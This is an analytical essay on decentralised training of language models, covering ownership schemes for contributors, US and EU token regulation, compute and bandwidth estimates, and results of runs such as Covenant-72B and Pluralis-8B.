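Most network tokens, including Bittensor's, give holders little beyond the right to sell. Contributors paid in these tokens can sell them immediately, which limits the risk from later decisions about the model, but their earnings still depend on the token's price.

Long's access credentials would come closer to full ownership, because holders could run the model, sell that right and exclude everyone else, as long as the weights stayed split up. Long left the technical details to later work, including the important question of whether a credential covers only the model it was issued for.

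Any value the credential has may not last long, since Raschka found the best open-weight model only months behind the best public closed ones. Once a free model matches the network's, few users will pay much more for a credential than it costs to run the free one, so contributors would have to recover their costs within months. A credential that also covered successor models would hold its value better, but it would be more like a company share, with early contributors earning money from later contributors' work.

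### Cooperatives, commons and public stakes

In a cooperative, members usually have one vote each regardless of how much they put in, and they divide any surplus according to their work or use. They generally cannot sell their membership at a market price. These rules stop a rich buyer from acquiring control but also make it harder to raise money, since a member who contributed a hundred times as much computing would still have one vote.

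In a commons, contributors give up more of their property rights. In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) want communities to own and govern AI models, with open source code, public funding and democratic decisions. Anyone could examine the models. The plan needs public funding because a model that anyone may copy generates little income to share.

Their best example is Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that wanted a model to help revive the Māori language. It collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in 10 days, bought GPUs at half price and trained the model locally with open-source tools. It kept one right to exclude, through a licence written to prevent others from using the recordings against the community. The project worked because people trusted the organisation and the task was narrow. Kostakis and Tympas argue that small specialised models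 can match larger ones, which is plausible for one language or one job, but the case offers little evidence about building a general model at the frontier.

With a public stake, a government or public fund owns part of the project on behalf of citizens, who cannot sell their share. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly share of the earnings from a fund built on oil revenue. Bostrom suggests that sovereign wealth funds, charities and religious bodies could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but the public has no vote over them.

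Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network, is also a precedent for tying public ownership to contribution. It gave member countries shares and votes according to how much they invested in the system and used it. According to Bostrom, a second chamber gave every country one vote, and the United States dominated the early years. Members earned a financial return. However, Intelsat had governments to enforce its terms, and the Soviet Union still built a rival.

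| Claim | Use the model | Exclude others | Take income | Sell the claim | Decide the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | No | Through the company | Yes | Yes | By votes, unless another class has more |
| Typical network tokens | Only if the token buys the service | Not if the weights are public | Usually only by resale | Yes | Often no vote |
| Access credentials (Long's plan) | Yes | Yes, if nobody can extract the weights | By selling access | Yes | More say for larger contributors |
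| Cooperative | Usually members | Yes | Members, by work or use | Usually not | One vote per member |
| Commons | Anyone | No, apart from licence terms | Little or none | No | The community |
| Public stake | Only by separate agreement | Through the project | Government budget or payments to citizens | Only by the public body | Officials or a public board |

### Does owning a share make contributors choose well?

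Long argues that ownership should be proportional to contribution because computing costs money, and people who pay for it themselves will support only models they expect to be useful and will look for the cheapest way to train them.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose a training run costs C in total and the finished model should be worth V. A contributor who pays c receives a fraction c/C of the model, so the expected gain is c × (V/C − 1). This is positive only when V is greater than C, whatever the size of the contribution. If a run costs $10 million and the model should be worth $15 million, someone who contributes $20,000 can expect $30,000 back. Payment in newly created tokens does not require the model to be worth more than it costs, since a network can pay them out whether or not anybody wants the model.

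The test is incomplete even by its own standard. A half-trained model may be worth nothing, so each contributor must also believe that enough others will join. Anyone who can sell early may care more about next month's price than about the finished model. Open entry can also attract too much computing, because new contributors will keep joining until the total cost reaches the model's expected value, even if their work hardly improves the model.

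Ownership does not ensure that contributors do honest work either. The contributor with the $20,000 share owns 0.2 per cent of the model. If they fake the work and this lowers the model's value by $100,000, they lose $200 and save nearly $20,000. Long recognises this incentive, and his design requires the network to check contributors' work.

The larger difficulty is that V measures only what a model is worth to buyers. If the $15 million model were popular with fraudsters, who used it to steal $30 million, the contributors would still make $5 million, and the victims would have no share and no vote. Long replies that a network's training data and methods would be public and that changes would need wide agreement. Those features would help outsiders notice a danger, but they would not give owners a reason to give up income. Long himself expects owners of a profitable model to be reluctant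 to switch it off.

Companies face the same temptation. When a few people have control, they can choose to resist it, but they may not. Anthropic warns investors that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Mowshowitz is sceptical, and thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. An open network could copy the idea of the Class T share and give some decisions to people with no financial stake, but it would then have a central authority again.

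Saleable claims also tend to move towards the rich, even if the first distribution is fair. Contributors have electricity bills and may need to sell quickly, while wealthy buyers can wait. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many soon sold theirs for cash, and by the late 1990s a few businessmen controlled much of the country's industry, though later auctions caused much of this concentration. Bostrom notes that the richest 1 per cent of Americans already own 54 per cent of public equities. Long's network would start out unequal too, because those with the most chips would earn the most credentials.

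A project could let contributors sell their income rights but not their votes, so that they could raise cash without handing over control. Anthropic's structure works roughly like this, and its founders can give away nearly all their wealth in the company and still keep the deciding vote. However, votes that can't be sold may stay with people who have lost interest or judgement. A network could make votes expire when their holders stop contributing.

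People whose writing and speech trained the model may get nothing, because Long's formula counts only computing. Kostakis and Tympas point to an earlier case, in which volunteers wrote much of the open-source software behind the large technology companies and many never profited. Te Hiku's speakers did better because one organisation negotiated for the whole group.

Paying writers individually would give each of them very little. A 100,000-word book comes to about 130,000 text tokens, and Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion. If such a model were worth $100 million and writers received all of it in proportion to the length of their work, the book's author would get about $12. A collective claim makes more sense, such as a share reserved for a data cooperative or a public fund. Those who contribute computing would then have to accept a smaller share.

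### How US and EU law classed these tokens at the end of 2026

In the United States, the main test of whether an unconventional investment is a security comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case involving the Howey company. A transaction is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money or something else of value into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from other people's managerial efforts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied this test to blockchain tokens in 2017, when it concluded that an online investment fund called The DAO had sold securities.

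On 17 March 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint interpretation with five categories of crypto asset. Crypto Valley Journal's *SEC and CFTC classify most crypto assets as non-securities* describes them:

- digital commodities, whose value comes from a working network and from supply and demand;
- digital collectibles, such as rights to art or items in a game;
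- digital tools, such as memberships and tickets;
- stablecoins, which aim to keep a steady price;
- digital securities, which are traditional financial products recorded on a blockchain.

Securities law always covers the last category and may also cover some stablecoins. The SEC (2026) also said that an asset outside that category can become part of an investment contract, which ends when the issuer has kept its promises or can no longer keep them. National Law Review's *Howey's Cryptonite* reports that the agencies named a dozen digital commodities, including Bitcoin, Ether and Solana.

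Long's credentials would probably resemble digital tools once the model was running. Before then, buyers would be relying on the developers to finish it, so the credentials would look much more like investment contracts. If so, securities law would protect buyers while the model was unfinished and might stop applying after it launched. Rights to profits and votes would make a credential more like a digital security, so a project that wants to avoid securities law has a reason to offer tokens with fewer rights, even though contributors would be better off with more.

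The agencies also said that rewards for protocol mining, work that helps run a blockchain, do not need to be registered as securities. Training a language model is different work, so the exemption may not cover it. The document is an interpretation without the force of a formal rule, and a later administration could reverse it unless Congress writes it into law.

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied in full since 30 December 2024. It covers tokens tied to one official currency, tokens tied to other assets, and a remaining group that includes "utility tokens", which only give access to something the issuer supplies. Ordinary EU securities law instead covers any token that works like a tradable share or another financial instrument.

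Anyone offering a token from the remaining group to the public normally has to publish a document describing the project and its risks. MiCA exempts tokens that a ledger creates automatically to reward people who maintain it or validate its transactions, and utility tokens that give access to a service already in operation. A credential for an untrained model would not qualify as the second kind because the service would not yet be running, and training a model is hard to describe as maintaining a ledger. Long's credentials would also combine access, resale and a say in decisions, so a European regulator could treat them as utility tokens or as something closer to shares, depending on the exact rights they carry.

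## Gathering enough computing power

Before a project asks anyone for machines, it needs to know how much computing power training its model will take. A rough estimate is six FLOP per weight per token of training text.

The six comes from the arithmetic of training. As a text token passes through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Working back through the model to find how each weight should change costs about twice as much, another four. Some large models use only part of their weights for each text token, and for those only the active weights count. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights but uses 288 billion at a time, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

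Estimating training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller run that Pluralis Research opened to anyone. Its model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion text tokens, which took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighteenth as much.

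An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format most training uses. The research group Epoch AI assumes that a large run achieves about 30 per cent of that peak. For its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, it took $2 an hour as the typical rent for an H100. The table applies both assumptions to runs of different sizes.

| Run | FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
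|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 10 | $50,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 23 | $110,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 185 | $0.9 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 39,000 | $185 million |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 | $930 million |

A small company could have rented the chips for any of the first three runs. The developers of those runs wanted to learn whether chip owners in different places could train a model together. They did not test whether a network can gather computing power worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

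The number of contributors is a poor guide to how much computing a project does. Over 40 days, 330 nodes contributed to Pluralis-8B, most of them consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections. The run processed about 170,000 text tokens a second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion FLOP its machines could theoretically have done. Those figures imply a combined peak of about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the same as 40 H100s. Covenant-72B took about 18 times as much total arithmetic as Pluralis-8B, with an average of only 17 participants in each round.

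### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest decentralised training runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest models had taken. The gap looked smaller a year later, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That upper limit is about 210 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and 3,900 times that used for Pluralis-8B.

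The smaller gap comes from a different comparison, not from the networks suddenly catching up. Covenant-72B still used about a thousandth of the training compute of Grok 4, Epoch AI's example of a frontier model. Kaplan's figure is a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It describes most of one company's models, while Epoch AI chose the largest known run from any company. Kaplan's figure is also a ceiling, and many Claude models used considerably less, so the gap to those is less than 210-fold. The largest Claude models may exceed the ceiling. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to have used more.

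The figures also cover different stages of training. The rule of six counts only the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Excluding reinforcement learning would narrow the gap further.

A network with 210 times the computing of Covenant-72B would not necessarily be able to train a Claude model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in AI ability came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2, a model from 2023. However, algorithms can leak or be rediscovered, and a network that used them would need less computing for the same result.

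Epoch AI also compared speeds, but its figure for the networks looks too high. It estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply a much slower run. Each participant processed about 11.8 million text tokens in a round of roughly 21 minutes. For 17 participants, that comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 81 days of continuous training. The network would then be more than 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre. Epoch AI's figure may be closer to the chips' peak speed.

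### Whether networks can grow fast enough

Epoch AI found that the computing power used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimated five and a half years, or 2031.

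The early growth started from a tiny base. One of the volunteer runs that Long cites trained a model of 72.5 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of Pluralis-8B. Going from a few dozen home computers to a few dozen servers is far easier than going from there to a large data centre. Growth of 20 times a year would put the record at about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March, fell short of that by a factor of 20, and Pluralis-8B, described in July, by a factor of nearly 400.

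The training compute of frontier models does not grow smoothly. OpenAI used about 100 times more for each full generation of GPT until GPT-5, which Epoch AI notes broke the pattern. If companies keep their training runs small and improve their algorithms instead, decentralised networks could match their training compute sooner and still have worse models.

To judge how far the networks might grow, Epoch AI looked at three pools of computing.

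At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equal to about 15.7 million H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 0.25 per cent of them for 100 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so others held most of the chips.

A chip that no frontier laboratory uses may still be busy, for example ranking search results or running another company's model. Its owner can also rent it out, so a decentralised network has to match the rent or offer something the rental market does not. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to take a much larger share of computing power within a few years, which would leave less for everyone else. Home graphics cards are harder to rent out and so should be cheaper to attract, but replacing a data centre takes a great many of them.

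Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, which helps drug research. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, it could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). That is more than 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and about the amount used for GPT-4, but only a fifth of Anthropic's ceiling.

The calculation assumes that volunteers would sustain their peak contribution for 100 days. Folding@home reached its peak in March 2020, when people rushed to help with coronavirus research. More than 2 million devices took part, but 1.4 million of them were ordinary processors, which are poor at training neural networks. Long gives a peak of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which would halve the result.

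Training would also waste some of that capacity. The Pluralis-8B training run turned about 22 per cent of its machines' theoretical peak into useful arithmetic, 63 per cent of the efficiency of H100s in one place. At 22 per cent, a second Folding@home would provide between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 5 to 10 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but at most a twentieth of 10²⁶.

Epoch AI's third pool of computing power is the equipment of Bitcoin miners. Unlike the Folding@home volunteers, miners do it for money. They compete to add entries to the Bitcoin ledger and earn new coins in return.

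### The argument for paying in tokens

Long contrasts Folding@home's volunteers with Bitcoin's miners to argue that networks must pay contributors. On his figures, the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own would have had a combined peak performance about 300 times that of Folding@home, so volunteers had gathered far less computing power than one company could buy. Bitcoin's miners, however, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while Meta's chips would draw 0.24 gigawatts at full power. Long concludes that a network with the right incentives can assemble about a hundred times more computing power than the largest private cluster. His own figures for power draw give a ratio of 71, and the estimate for Bitcoin could be a third higher or lower.

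The larger problem is that electricity is a poor measure of useful computing. Long chose watts because mining involves no floating-point arithmetic, which training needs. Bitcoin mining chips can do little except compute one mathematical function, and nobody can train a model on them. A training network would have to persuade people to buy different hardware.

The money people invested in Bitcoin mining is a more sensible measure. Epoch AI multiplied one mining company's cost of $30 million per unit of mining capacity by the network's 943 units, which gives about $28 billion. It rounded this to $30 billion, roughly the price of a single AI site drawing one gigawatt. The same money buys one gigawatt instead of 17 because AI chips cost far more per gigawatt than mining chips. Such a site could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still well above the amount used to train Grok 4.

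So tokens have got strangers to build something on the scale of one very large AI data centre, worth about 200 times the combined venture funding of the six start-ups that Kryś and colleagues counted. This is the best evidence that Long's plan could work. But companies have scaled up since Long made the comparison. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than all of Bitcoin's equipment is worth.

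Bitcoin also had advantages that a training network lacks. Miners earned more than $9 billion in 2022, mostly in new coins, which had value because many people wanted to hold bitcoin for reasons unrelated to mining. A training network's token would need buyers on a similar scale before the model brought in any revenue. Miners also work almost independently, and anyone can check their results instantly, whereas machines that train a model must constantly exchange data, and faked work is hard to detect.

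Ethereum, another blockchain, is a closer precedent in one respect, because until September 2022 its miners mainly used graphics cards, which can also train neural networks. The example shows that tokens can attract suitable chips. But these miners too could work separately, so it leaves open whether the chips could train one large model together.

Covenant-72B is a small but direct test of paying contributors in tokens. Each round had room for 20 contributors, and payment attracted an average of 24 active participants, with at least 70 taking part at some point. On average, only 17 submissions passed the checks and counted towards the model, and the developers had to lengthen the training schedule because participation was lower than planned. The run used about 135 data-centre chips at a time, compared with the 39,000 H100s in the table.

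### Computing for experiments

All these estimates cover the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Laboratories spend much more on earlier work, including trial runs, artificial training data and models they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and final runs took 9.6 per cent of it, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies with much smaller budgets.

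These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the money. Even so, a $185 million run would mean a total cost of about $800 million at MiniMax's ratio and $1.9 billion at OpenAI's.

A network that follows the leaders could skip some of this, because it can read their papers, study their models and avoid ideas that have already failed. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation. It may also have learned directly from a rival, since Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai also trails the frontier and divides its spending much as OpenAI did, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

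Without running experiments, a network would struggle to do more than follow other developers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers who lack computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work. In his simple model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experimental computing to the power 0.45. By this formula, a project with as many researchers as a large laboratory but a hundredth of its computing power would progress at about an eighth of the speed.

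Scattered machines may be better suited to experiments than to one giant run, since many experiments are small and separate. Paying for the experiments is harder. Covenant-72B's rewards depended mainly on how much a participant's work improved the shared model, and a failed experiment doesn't improve it, even when the result is useful to know. Under rules like these, contributors have no reason to run experiments, so the project's founders would have to pay for them from their own, much smaller budgets.

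## Training one model over the internet

Tokens may bring together enough chips to train a single model, but ordinary training methods are designed for chips that can exchange data almost constantly. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on scattered devices, attributes the difficulty to size. Models and their training text are now so much larger than a decade ago that no single machine can do the work.

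Servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes per second, and a message arrives within a few millionths of a second. Avraham and colleagues designed the Pluralis-8B run for internet links of a few hundred megabits per second, with delays of hundredths to tenths of a second. These links are roughly a thousand times slower than those in a data centre.

### Why ordinary training would take 5,000 years

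The simplest way to train a model on many machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a complete copy of the model, reads different text and calculates a gradient for each weight, which is a number that shows which way to change the weight and how strongly. The machines average their gradients before changing any weights, so all the copies stay identical. They repeat this for every batch of text.

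Epoch AI worked out what this would mean over home connections for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion text tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a node with a 60 megabit-per-second link would send and receive one 32-bit number per weight:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.

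Making 235,000 updates at 8 days each would take about 5,000 years, excluding computation time. With a connection of one gigabit per second, it would still take about 300 years. Epoch AI also calculated that limiting each exchange to ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Covenant-72B.

Training can be fast even when the chips are far apart. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, and reached more than 96 per cent of the speed of the same number of chips on one site. As a single company, NVIDIA could choose its sites and connections, whereas a network of strangers has to use whatever connections its contributors have.

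### Exchanging less data, less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method in which each node trains alone for many steps before exchanging results with the others. According to Epoch AI, the nodes could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold.

Between exchanges, each copy of the model learns from different text, so the copies drift apart. Averaging them gives a slightly worse model than ordinary training, in which a single model learns from all the text at every step.

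Covenant-72B used a descendant called SparseLoCo, which also compresses what the nodes send. Lidin and colleagues describe a round as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights and takes 30 training steps on its own text.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives one change per weight.
3. It adds 95 per cent of whatever it left unsent in the previous round.
4. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096, keeps the 64 largest in each block, and rounds each of those to one of four values.
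5. It uploads them and stores the remainder for the next round.
6. It downloads the updates that the scoring program has selected, averages them, and subtracts the average from the weights it started with. All the copies are then identical again.

The stored remainder makes such heavy compression possible. A weight that needs many small changes would never rank in the top 64 in any one round, but its unsent changes add up until they are large enough to send.

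The nodes send only one value in 64, using 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position in the block. That is 14 bits for every 64 weights instead of 64 × 32 = 2,048 bits, a compression ratio of 146.

A full 32-bit copy of the changes to 72 billion weights is 2.3 trillion bits, which takes 6.4 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Compressed by a factor of 146, it takes under 3 minutes. The nodes also send it only once every 30 steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400. The same saving would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a little over one year at 60 megabits per second, or to less than two months at 500.

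That calculation leaves out the time each participant spends downloading everyone else's updates. Sending one update takes under 3 minutes, but with 20 contributors, each must also download 19 updates of about 2 gigabytes each, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. With 100 contributors, the downloads would take about 50 minutes, much longer than the 20 minutes of training in each round. A larger network would need faster links or some machines to do the averaging for everyone.

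The exchange time reported for Covenant-72B is hard to reconcile with its stated bandwidth limits. Lidin and colleagues measured an average exchange of 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. They also give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, the upload would take 143 seconds and the downloads ten minutes, and the chips would compute for only about 62 per cent of the time. The links may have been faster than the stated limits, or the transfers may have partly overlapped with training.

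Another drawback of data parallelism is that every participant needs memory for the whole model. For each weight, a node stores the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages that steady the updates. If all four numbers are 32 bits, a model with 72 billion weights needs about 1,150 gigabytes. That is roughly the memory of six B200 chips, before any space for the calculations, which helps explain why each participant had to bring eight.

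### Splitting the model between machines

A home graphics card can hold only part of a model that size. Language models process text through a series of layers, and Long pointed out in 2024 that one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 gigabytes.

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a few consecutive layers of the model, called a stage. The first machine turns text into lists of numbers called activations and passes them to the next machine, which continues from there. The last machine predicts the text and measures the error, called the loss. Corrections then travel back through the machines, and each machine uses them to work out how to change its own weights.

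The machines have to do this for every piece of text, so they can't save up their messages for 20 minutes. In Pluralis-8B, each text token produced 5,120 numbers at every boundary between stages. A passage of 4,096 text tokens therefore produced 671 megabits, which takes more than 3 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The machines in the middle stages needed only about 0.3 seconds for the arithmetic, so without compression they would have spent most of their time waiting.

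An early answer was SWARM, which Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023. It keeps several copies of each stage and routes work around slow or broken machines. By Long's account, it trained a model with 1.3 billion weights over 200 megabit-per-second links at about half the normal speed. Ryabinin and colleagues also noticed that slow links matter less as models grow. Doubling the length of the activation lists doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic, so each machine has more to compute while it waits for data.

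Pluralis added much stronger compression. It restricted each layer's output to about 51 fixed directions out of 5,120. A machine then sends about 51 numbers per text token instead of 5,120, and the next machine can reconstruct the full list exactly. The same passage shrinks to about 7 megabits and takes about 0.03 seconds to send. The restriction also limits the model, which has 8.6 billion weights to train, compared with about 12 billion in an unrestricted model of the same shape.

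In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) tried simpler compression for a network on Bittensor. When they inserted narrow layers between the stages, the model learned much more slowly. They attribute this to the loss of residual connections, the paths that carry earlier results past a layer unchanged. Their replacement preserves part of the residual path and compresses activations by a factor of up to 128, but they describe the results as preliminary. Their design also needs a central program to assign layers to miners and signal when to merge their work.

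Pluralis's machines also had to exchange weights, because several of them held copies of each stage and those copies drifted apart. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged 5 per cent of their weights while they kept training, so they covered the whole stage every 400 steps. If one copy handled a passage on the way forward and another handled its corrections, the corrections no longer matched the original calculation, because the copies had drifted. In a test on a model with about 1 billion weights, the loss was 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps when the corrections could go to any copy, so Pluralis sent them back to the machine that had done the original work.

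People can leave such a network without warning. Outside machines left Pluralis-8B 607 times, more than 15 times a day, and around step 40,000 a large group left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In tests on the smaller model, learning slowed badly when fewer than about 85 per cent of a stage's machines completed the averaging. The software therefore shut down any machine that failed two of its last three rounds.

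Before a newcomer's machine could contribute, it downloaded an older copy of its stage, spent 400 steps absorbing the averages, and did 100 practice steps. At about 50 seconds per step, the 500 steps took roughly seven hours.

### Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet. Most of the work is generating many attempts at each task, and the machines can do this without exchanging data with each other. An attempt of 10,000 text tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, which an ordinary connection can send almost instantly.

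Sending out the new weights is the slow part. A 32-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Machines can avoid waiting by generating attempts with an older version, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run so far. More than 800 nodes generated the attempts used to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The system discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, because the model could learn nothing from them. This moved more of the work to the nodes, which used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the weights.

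INTELLECT-2 improved a model that a large company had already paid to train, so it shows that a network can do the later stage of training but doesn't show that it can do the first. Prime Intellect then trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised system. Epoch AI thinks that run is a step towards larger decentralised ones, but the choice of a centralised system suggests that the company still found a single cluster more practical.

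### What the main runs achieved

| Run | Method | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit numbers every 100 steps | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100 chips | 82% of time spent computing |
| Consilience, on Psyche (2025) | DeMo, exchanging the largest changes at every step | Approved nodes | No comparable figure |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Reinforcement learning on a finished model | More than 800 nodes | No comparable figure |
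| Covenant-72B (2026) | SparseLoCo, exchanging every 30 steps | Average of 17 per round, at least 70 in all | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pipeline of seven stages | 330 contributor nodes, about 61 at once, plus Pluralis's own | 63% of the speed of H100s in one place, for the same theoretical peak |

The efficiency figures measure different things. INTELLECT-1 trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes. Its 82 per cent is the share of time when its chips were not waiting, which does not measure how much useful arithmetic they did. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply that each B200 in the Covenant-72B run managed about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly a fifth of its peak. Pluralis-8B achieved about 24 per cent of its machines' peak during its most productive period, so the two runs were fairly close on this measure,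 even though 94.5 and 63 look far apart.

Long argued in 2024 that idle time matters less in a decentralised network, because people can lend chips they also use for everyday tasks. This may be true of a gaming computer at night, but it is less true of a rented server with eight B200s, because the renter pays for every hour.

Lidin and colleagues compared three of the decentralised models with models that companies and research groups had trained in ordinary clusters. They used MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a description). The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the models saw no example questions first.

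| Model | Training | Weights | Text tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralised | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | Decentralised | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Decentralised | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
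| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1 scored below the smaller Llama 2 7B on all three tests, but it was trained on only half as much text. Epoch AI found it about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Alibaba model from about the same time trained with a similar amount of computing. This suggests that the network produced a model roughly as capable as one trained elsewhere with the same amount of computing.

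Consilience did worse, scoring 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25 because each question has four possible answers. Nous Research trained it with its own DeMo method, which sends the larger changes first and holds back the small ones until they add up. The comparison may be unfair. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the first run and described the training as still under way, and most of them work for a competitor, Covenant AI. But Consilience has four times as many weights as INTELLECT-1 and was trained on slightly more text, so it should have been better than this.

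Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the approach works. It beat LLM360 K2 and roughly matched Llama 2 70B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, though it trailed both on HellaSwag. It was trained on somewhat less text than K2 and little more than half as much as Llama 2 70B. The comparison can't show how much training over the internet reduced quality, because the models also learned from different text. Covenant-72B used DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web pages published in 2024, and better text could have made up for a worse training method. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same text in one data centre, which would be expensive.

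The developers also had to intervene during the run. They held the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) steady for 13,500 steps to lengthen the schedule. Late in training the loss stopped improving, so they reduced the multiplier on each round's combined update from 1 to 0.65.

Covenant AI then trained a chat version outside the network, on about 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked examples. It scored 63.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while the chat versions of Llama 2 70B and K2 scored 52.2 and 79.0 per cent. It was the best of the three at following precise instructions and at MATH, a set of competition problems, but its MATH score was only 26.3 per cent.

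Pluralis has published less evidence about quality. Avraham and colleagues judge the model by its training loss, which reached 2.41. Its loss was slightly higher than that of a centralised run with the same compression, which is good evidence that unreliable machines and the constant joining and leaving of participants did little harm. Because both runs used compression, the comparison doesn't show how much harm the compression itself did. The centralised run also covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

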